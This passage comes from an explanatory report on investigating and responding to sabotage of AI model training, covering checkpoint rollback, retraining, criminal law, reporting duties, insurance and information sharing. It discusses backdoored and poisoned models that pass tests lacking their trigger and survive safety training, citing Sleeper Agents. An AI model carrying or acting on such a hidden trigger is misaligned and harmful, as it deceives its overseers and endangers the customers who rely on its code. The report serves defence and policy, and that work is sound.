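The recordings also suggest that OpenAI at first underestimated their extent. It dated the installation to around 28 September, two days before it found the device, but 160 hours of audio can't fit into two days. Prosecutors now say that Alfozan recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September, which would mean he started well before the date OpenAI identified. In October the company said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, a statement based on the evidence it had then.

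A company investigating sabotage should assume that it may have started before the first alteration found. The company can list everything else that the same account, machine or data supplier could have changed, and then every model and program that used those things. A theory about motive can help investigators decide where to look first, but they shouldn't stop looking because the theory seems to fit. If they think a rival wanted to delay the project, they may find the code that slowed training and miss a backdoor.

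Investigators can quickly find when the fault appeared by testing a checkpoint from the middle of the run, then one from the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Eight tests are enough for 250 checkpoints. This works only if the fault persists once it appears and the tests reliably detect it, so it won't work for a backdoor whose trigger investigators don't know.

### Choosing a checkpoint to restore

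When nobody knows when the compromise happened, the company has to weigh the work it would lose by rolling back further against the risk of keeping a sabotaged version. Signed checkpoints and logs can narrow the range of possible dates if the saboteur couldn't forge them.

Suppose again that losing a day's training on 10,000 chips costs $480,000. The unexplained edit was made just under 10 days ago, by an account that gained access just under 30 days ago. An independent team last examined a checkpoint 60 days ago. Investigators estimate a 30% chance that the 10-day-old checkpoint is already corrupted, 5% for the 30-day-old one and 1% for the 60-day-old one. The table shows the expected cost of restoring each checkpoint, in millions of dollars, for three possible losses from restoring a corrupted one. All figures are invented.

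| Checkpoint restored | Cost of repeated training | Expected cost if a bad restart loses 20 | If it loses 100 | If it loses 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days old | 4.8 | 10.8 | 34.8 | 154.8 |
| 30 days old | 14.4 | 15.4 | 19.4 | 39.4 |
| 60 days old | 28.8 | 29.0 | 29.8 | 33.8 |

The newest of the three restart points is best if a bad restart would lose less than about $38 million, and the oldest is best if it would lose more than $360 million. Going back too far wastes sound work and delays the project, but not going back far enough is often worse, because the company then builds on a corrupted model while believing it has solved the problem.

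The possible loss depends on the saboteur's motive. Someone who only wanted to make the model worse has probably done damage that later tests would reveal, but someone who planted a backdoor may have done damage that surfaces only after customers rely on the model. A company that can't tell which motive it faces should assume the larger loss if it intends to use the model widely. But if the saboteur wanted to cause delay, a 60-day rollback would achieve that. He could even provoke a rollback by leaving a harmless but suspicious edit in an old file.

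If the company restarts training from a trusted checkpoint, the code, data and settings must also be clean, or the new run will repeat the damage. The company should also keep the suspect checkpoint as evidence, and comparing it with a trusted one may show what the saboteur changed.

### When the model has to be retrained

A suspected backdoor is harder to deal with because the company can't confirm that the backdoor is gone. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived standard safety training, and a backdoored model can pass every test that lacks the trigger. It is safer to return to a checkpoint from before the poisoned data and train again without that data. If the poison entered during post-training, the company can keep the pre-trained model and repeat only the later stage. If the poison was in the web data from the beginning, every checkpoint is suspect and the company may have to start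 again. Even that may fail if nobody has identified the poisoned documents, since the new model could learn the same backdoor from them.

A weak suspicion rarely justifies retraining the model. If retraining costs $50 million and the chance of a backdoor is 6%, retraining is worthwhile only if removing a backdoor would prevent a loss of more than about $830 million. Meanwhile, the company can withdraw the model from uses where a hidden trigger could do the most harm, such as writing security software. It should also check any newer models trained on the suspect model's output.

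Flaws in code the model has already written remain in use after the company retrains or deletes the model, so the company needs a record of which version wrote which code. Without that record, it may have to treat all code written while the model was in use as suspect. Assuming a careful reviewer reads 300 lines an hour, reading two million lines would take about 6,700 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work.

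The company should start by checking code that handles passwords or payments, or that strangers can reach over the internet. If investigators know the trigger, they can prioritize code written when the trigger was present. An AI reviewer can speed this up, but it should not be the suspect model or one trained on its output, since either might overlook the same flaws. For the most sensitive programs, rewriting the code may take less work than proving it safe. The company should also replace any passwords and keys that the code could have exposed.

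### Telling others and changing the plan

Customers who run the model or its code need to know which versions are suspect, when the company released them and what to check. Publishing a suspect's name or a theory about motive, which customers don't need, could harm an innocent person. The company may have to warn customers before it has identified the saboteur, even though the warning could alert that person. OpenAI could wait until after the arrest to make its public statement because the listening device hadn't altered anything its customers were running.

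Police can obtain evidence that a company can't. When the FBI searched Alfozan's home, it found electronic components similar to those in the devices, according to The Hacker News, and the recordings were on his own laptop. Investigators need whatever evidence about motive the company has, but the company can report what happened without any. It may also have a separate legal duty to report by a deadline.

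The company should then revise its threat model, even if it never learns the motive. In the OpenAI case, an executive meeting room had no camera, and an employee could allegedly get in without permission. He also allegedly used a company AI tool to find out which rooms executives met in. OpenAI could fix all three weaknesses without knowing whether he was a spy or a tinkerer.

An investigation that concludes the failure was an accident can still improve the next one. In the example of the failed training run, 0.5% of innocent runs contained an edit that nobody could explain. If the company cut that figure to 0.05% by requiring a written reason for every change, finding an unexplained edit would imply about a 38% chance of sabotage instead of 6%.

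## What does the law punish and require when the motive is unknown?

A company that reports sabotage to the police doesn't have to explain why anyone did it. For most criminal offences, prosecutors have to prove that the accused meant to cause the damage, but not why. An engineer who deletes a checkpoint out of spite commits the same offence as one who deletes it for a bribe. Motive matters mainly for insurance and for some of the most serious charges, which require a link to a foreign power or a political aim.

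Prosecutors still like to show a motive, because jurors more readily believe that harm was deliberate when they know why someone wanted to cause it. Judges may also consider motive in sentencing.

### Insiders who had permission to be there

The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), treats entering a computer and damaging one as separate offences. The Ninth Circuit's *Intentional Damage to a Protected Computer*, a model instruction for juries in California and other western states, lists the elements of the damage offence, which do not include motive. The accused must have knowingly sent a program, information, code or a command to a computer, and in doing so must have intentionally impaired the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information "without authorization". The computer must also have some connection with interstate or foreign commerce,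 a bank or the federal government, which an AI company's servers would almost certainly have.

An insider may argue that he had authorisation. Michael Thomas, who managed IT operations at the software company ClickMotive, tried this defence. After the company fired his friend, he spent a weekend deleting 625 backup files, disabling future backups and entering false contact details so that colleagues would get no alerts. He also changed a setting so that remote access would fail the next time someone rebooted the system. He argued that his job gave him full access and included deleting files, so nothing he deleted could be unauthorised damage. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, rejected the argument. It held that the offence covers intentional damage by anyone without permission for that particular act.

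The case also shows how a jury can tell sabotage from maintenance. Witnesses testified that neither a normal malfunction nor a beginner's mistakes would explain the damage. Thomas had used a colleague's credentials to enter the office, and he fled to Brazil two days before the grand jury met. He told the FBI that he was "frustrated" and wanted to make his replacement's job harder. The judges treated this as further evidence that he hadn't been maintaining the system, but said the harmful acts alone would have been enough.

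The nearest precedent for sabotaging an AI model is probably the case of Davis Lu, a software developer at an Ohio company. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*, Lu began sabotaging his employer's systems after a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and access. He wrote code that crashed servers, deleted colleagues' profile files and created a "kill switch" that would lock out every user if the company disabled his account. The switch activated in September 2019 and affected thousands of people around the world. In March 2025, a jury convicted him of intentionally damaging protected computers, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison that August.

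Like a backdoor in a model, Lu's kill switch did nothing until a certain condition arose, but it was far easier to trace. He had named it "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", and his colleagues could read the code. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code* adds that he called another program "Hakai", Japanese for "destruction". A backdoor spread over billions of weights contains no readable names like these, so prosecutors would have to rely on access logs, the poisoned data and whatever the engineer had written to other people.

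The CFAA's access offence is less useful against insiders. *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police sergeant who took money to look up a number plate in a database he had permission to use. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Ends Long Running Circuit Split over CFAA* (2021) explains that, under the Supreme Court's ruling, a person "exceeds authorized access" only by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to him. An improper motive for opening a file doesn't put it off limits. An engineer with permission to open a post-training dataset therefore doesn't commit the access offence by opening it to poison it.

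She might commit it by opening a dataset that the company had closed to her. But the Court didn't settle whether the barrier has to be technical, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*. If a company forbids access in a written policy but leaves the files open to everyone, a prosecutor may be unable to use this charge. Least privilege therefore has a legal benefit as well as a practical one.

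### Is a corrupted model a damaged computer?

Banerjee and Aarne believe that nobody has tested the CFAA in court against authorised employees who subvert a model. This gap is smaller than it sounds, because Thomas and Lu were both convicted despite having legitimate access. Neither case involved a trained model, though, and a defence lawyer would still have several arguments.

One is about the meaning of damage. The Fifth Circuit noted that courts have applied different tests. A court in New York found damage where a system no longer works as it did when the owner got it "and has an unwanted characteristic". A court in Florida looked for some loss in the completeness or usability of data. A hidden backdoor is an unwanted characteristic, but the model may be as usable as ever. If the data was poisoned before training began, the defence could add that the model never worked differently. Prosecutors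 might do better to argue that the engineer damaged the dataset, which was clean before she altered it.

It could be just as hard to show that an engineer lacked permission to change a model's training. Thomas had no plausible reason to disable the backups, but adding training conversations is part of an engineer's job. The judges in his case looked to the "expected norms of intended use", and ClickMotive had no specific rule on deleting backups. An AI company could help its own case by writing down what nobody may train a model to do. A written rule would matter most if an executive had ordered the change, since the engineer would say her boss had given permission.

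The law is even less clear on strangers who poison public data, as Poison Fountain's supporters do. A prosecutor would have to show that the person who published the text caused its transmission and that the damage was unauthorised, even though the company chose to take the text without asking. No court seems to have ruled on this.

### Putting a price on the damage

Prosecutors also have to prove the size of the loss to get a long sentence. In *United States v. Umeti* (2026), the Fourth Circuit considered the case of a man whom a jury had convicted of infecting companies' computers with malware. The maximum sentence for the damage offence was ten years if the victims had lost at least $5,000 within a year, and one year otherwise. A witness from one company described three months of cleaning up, two new laptops and calls to every customer. She never said what this work cost, so the court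 ruled that the ten-year maximum did not apply.

The cost of investigating an attack and restoring the system counts towards the $5,000. In the earlier example, repeating one day's training on 10,000 chips cost $480,000, or 96 times the threshold. On the Fourth Circuit's reading, lost sales count only if an interruption of service caused them. A saboteur who made a model slightly worse might drive away many customers without interrupting service. A company should therefore record staff hours and computing costs from the first day of an investigation. Prosecutors can also obtain the ten-year maximum by showing that the damage affected at least ten computers in a year, which may be easy when a training run uses thousands.

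### Computer crime in Britain and the EU

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 suits data poisoning better than the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) does. It covers unauthorised acts meant to impair a computer, a program or the reliability of data, as well as reckless ones. An engineer with legitimate access who slips untested material into a dataset, knowing that it might ruin the model and not caring, could be guilty in the UK. US prosecutors would have to prove that she intended the damage, because the CFAA's offence of reckless damage requires unauthorised access.

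Under the British Act, a person who is responsible for a computer and entitled to decide on an act doesn't need anyone else's consent. Ordinary employees could still be prosecuted, but a senior executive might have a defence. A court could hold that no executive is entitled to secretly corrupt the company's own model, especially if the board has said so.

EU Directive 2013/40 requires member states to punish people who intentionally and "without right" damage or alter computer data, or seriously hinder a system, at least when the case isn't minor. Each country writes its own offence and can set heavier penalties than the directive's minimum. If a company has staff in several countries, the same act may therefore carry quite different sentences.

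### Foreign powers and political causes

Some offences depend on what the saboteur was trying to achieve. The U.S. Code's *Destruction of national-defense materials, national-defense premises, or national-defense utilities* punishes wilful damage to such things with up to 20 years in prison, but only if the person intended to obstruct the national defence. *Production of Defective National-Defense Material, National-Defense Premises, Or National-Defense Utilities* (2023) requires the same intent and covers people who deliberately make defence material defective. Of the sabotage offences, this one best fits a backdoor in a military drone, though whether model weights count as "material" is probably an open question.

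Prosecutors have less to prove in wartime or a declared national emergency. *Destruction of war material, war premises, or war utilities* requires only that the saboteur had "reason to believe" his act might obstruct defence activities, and it raises the maximum sentence to 30 years.

The sabotage offence in the UK's *National Security Act 2023* covers intentional or reckless damage to any asset. The saboteur must have acted for a purpose that he knew, or should have known, was prejudicial to the safety or interests of the UK. He must also have acted for or on behalf of a foreign power, and have known or had reason to know it. An arsonist who takes money from an anonymous account to burn down a data centre may therefore be guilty even if he never asked who was paying. The Act also covers someone who intends to benefit a foreign power without working for one, and prosecutors then needn't identify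 the power. An employee with a grudge against his manager would fall outside this offence, but the Computer Misuse Act would still apply to him.

US economic espionage law has a similar requirement. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). He had taken documents about the chips and supercomputers that Google uses to train AI. Each theft count carries up to ten years and each espionage count up to 15. The longer maximum applies because of the link to the Chinese government. Prosecutors pointed to Ding's application to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai. His lawyers replied that the government was asking jurors to "speculate" about what he would have done with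 the documents.

Prosecutors charged Ding with theft in March 2024 and added the espionage counts 11 months later. In a sabotage case, they can likewise charge the damage first and allege a foreign connection only if they find evidence of one. In the OpenAI recording case, the US Department of Justice also began with a charge that doesn't require a foreign connection, intercepting oral communications.

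The economic espionage statute covers altering and destroying trade secrets as well as copying them, so it might apply to a foreign agent who wrecked a model's secret weights. Banerjee and Aarne think it clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. The ordinary trade secret offence requires an intention to benefit someone economically. An engineer who corrupts a model out of anger or principle would probably not be guilty of either offence, so prosecutors would have to rely on the damage offence, despite its uncertainties.

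Terrorism law depends on the saboteur's aims too. In the US, the sentence can rise steeply if he committed certain crimes, including serious computer damage, to coerce a government or retaliate against it. Someone who burned down a data centre to force Congress to ban AI might get the longer sentence, but someone who did it to punish the owner would not. Under the UK's Terrorism Act 2000, an act counts as terrorism only if it is meant to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause and, usually, to influence a government or intimidate the public. If prosecutors can't establish such aims, they can still charge the saboteur with arson.

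| Offence | State of mind | Further aim or link | Usual maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US computer damage (CFAA) | Intent to damage | None | 10 years, or 1 if the loss is small |
| US damage to defence material | Wilful damage | Intent to obstruct national defence | 20 years, or life if someone dies |
| US economic espionage | Knowing theft, alteration or destruction of a trade secret | Intended or known benefit to a foreign government | 15 years |
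| UK Computer Misuse Act, impairment | Intent or recklessness | None | 10 years |
| UK National Security Act, sabotage | Intent or recklessness | Purpose prejudicial to the UK, and a foreign power | Life |
| EU Directive 2013/40 | Intent | None | Set by each country |

### What developers have to do

Companies also have legal duties, and these hardly depend on the saboteur's motive either. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to take measures against data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components "where appropriate". It also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", a phrase that describes outsiders better than staff. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

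Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets out the details. Delaney and colleagues note that signatories commit to protecting their models against insider threats and describing all their security measures to the EU's AI Office. Companies that don't sign must still show that they comply with the Act.

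California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan that includes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification "by internal or external parties". They must also report to the state on the risks of using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act, whose text Delaney and colleagues describe as substantially identical, applies from 1 January 2027. Both laws oblige a company to follow its own plan but set no minimum standard for that plan, so a company could comply by following a weak one.

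| Rule | Applies from | Tampering | Insiders | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Measures against data and model poisoning | Not mentioned | Under Article 73, generally within 15 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025 | Adequate cybersecurity | Not mentioned | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice | On signing | Description of all security measures | Protection against insider threats | Within 2 to 15 days |
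| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Published plan for securing unreleased weights | The plan covers them | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | As in California | As in California | Within 72 hours |

A lot of sabotage may never trigger the reporting deadlines. Under SB 53, unauthorised modification of a model's weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company that found a backdoor before anyone came to harm might not have to report it, even though other developers would badly want to know. The EU code is stricter, because a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable even if no one is injured.

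Separate EU rules for cloud and data centre operators, known as NIS2, come closest to dealing with an unknown motive. An operator must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and must say whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act. It doesn't have to identify a culprit or a motive. This seems a sensible model for AI developers, since a company can often tell that someone altered a file long before it knows who did it.

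### Suing the saboteur

A company can sue as well as call the police, and a lawsuit requires a lower standard of proof than a prosecution. A US civil court generally has to find only that the claim is more likely true than not. In the earlier example of the failed training run, an unexplained edit and missing log entries together implied about a 55% chance of sabotage. That is far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, but it might be just enough in a civil case if the company could also show who did it.

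The CFAA allows some victims to sue. Cooley's *US Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2021) predicts that courts will limit such suits after *Van Buren* to "technological harms" to computers or data. These would include a deleted checkpoint but not a damaged reputation. Victims have two years to sue from the act or from discovering the damage, so a company that finds a backdoor three years after it was planted may still be able to sue.

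Collecting the money is harder. The court ordered Thomas to repay $131,391, roughly what ClickMotive had spent on repairs, and ByteDance is seeking about $1.1 million from its former intern. Sabotage of a large model could cost far more than any employee owns. If retraining cost $50 million and the responsible engineer could pay $500,000, the company would recover 1% of its loss. A suit could also force the company to disclose how its data filters work. And if a foreign state was behind the attack, sovereign immunity may well protect it.

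A claim against a data supplier is more promising, because the supplier may have assets and insurance. The contract can make the supplier liable for any poisoned data it delivers, whether the cause was a bribed worker, an activist or carelessness. The company then has to prove where the data came from, which it can do with provenance records, and can leave the police to investigate the motive.

### Insurance and the question of who did it

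Attribution can matter more to an insurer than to a prosecutor. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya, which the US and UK governments blamed on the Russian military, spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. The drug maker Merck put its losses at about $1.4 billion. Several insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, holding that the exclusion required military action and didn't cover this attack, whether or not a government had launched it. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024.

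Insurers have since rewritten their policies. Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, has required exclusions for state-backed attacks in standalone cyber policies that begin or renew from 31 March 2023. At a minimum, the policies must exclude such attacks when they seriously impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. They must also set out how the insurer and policyholder will decide whether a state was responsible. In one set of model clauses, the main evidence is whether the government of the country where the affected computers are located blames another state. Until it does, the insurer may rely on any reasonable inference about who was responsible, and needn't pay.

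An insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, so uncertainty about the culprit tends to favour the policyholder eventually, though perhaps not quickly. An official accusation tends to favour the insurer, so if a government blamed a foreign state on thin evidence, the victim could lose its cover.

This exclusion can also remove cover for the company's largest losses. In the earlier example, a company that guarded only its training code would lose $2 million if an insider attacked and $60 million if a state did. A policy with a broad exclusion for state-backed attacks would cover the $2 million loss but not the $60 million one, so buying it would be a poor reason to leave the data unguarded.

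Property policies, which cover physical damage, usually exclude war, so the owner of a data centre in the Gulf would have needed separate cover for drone strikes. Some standard US property policies exclude dishonest acts by employees but still cover destruction by them, so they would pay for a server that an employee smashed but not for one he stole. A company should check whether its policy treats a model's weights as property.

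### Sharing warnings and testing defences

Prosecutions and insurance payments come too late to warn the next target. In many industries, companies exchange warnings through an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI version under the Department of Homeland Security. Banerjee and Aarne object that this version would serve the critical infrastructure sectors that use AI and leave out the companies that develop it. They want the centre to include developers, data centre operators and intelligence agencies. The agencies would tell companies which groups were attacking the sector, and companies would report the attack methods they had seen.

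Sharing findings could help a good deal even if nobody knew the attackers' aims. Suppose each of five companies independently has a 20% chance of noticing that a certain website serves poisoned text. Sharing would raise each company's chance of being protected from 20% to about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), because one company's discovery would protect all five.

The obstacle is partly legal, because antitrust law restricts what competitors may tell each other. Banerjee and Aarne warn that existing protections for sharing information about cyberattacks don't necessarily cover data poisoning, and they want the government to create an explicit exemption. Developers already have an information-sharing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but the government doesn't take part and the agreement lacks that legal protection. No government centre that includes the developers seems to have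 opened yet.

Banerjee and Aarne also propose government-led exercises that simulate attacks on AI companies. Their precedent is Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team simulated attacks on US military networks and infrastructure using only publicly available tools. The defences proved inadequate, and the findings eventually led to the creation of US Cyber Command. In the AI exercises, intelligence agencies would try to break into a developer's systems. Separately, specialist firms with various levels of access would try to corrupt a model.

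The second group would work on replica systems, because a successful attack on a real training run could waste millions of dollars. Banerjee and Aarne admit that this makes the exercise less realistic, and they don't know how to test pre-training data poisoning, which has to survive every later stage of training. They would begin with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three in the second year. By the third year, participation could become compulsory for developers that have large federal contracts or whose work the government considers critical infrastructure.

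No one seems to have announced such a programme. The government would classify the results and give companies only anonymised lessons, so the public might hear little about one even if it began.
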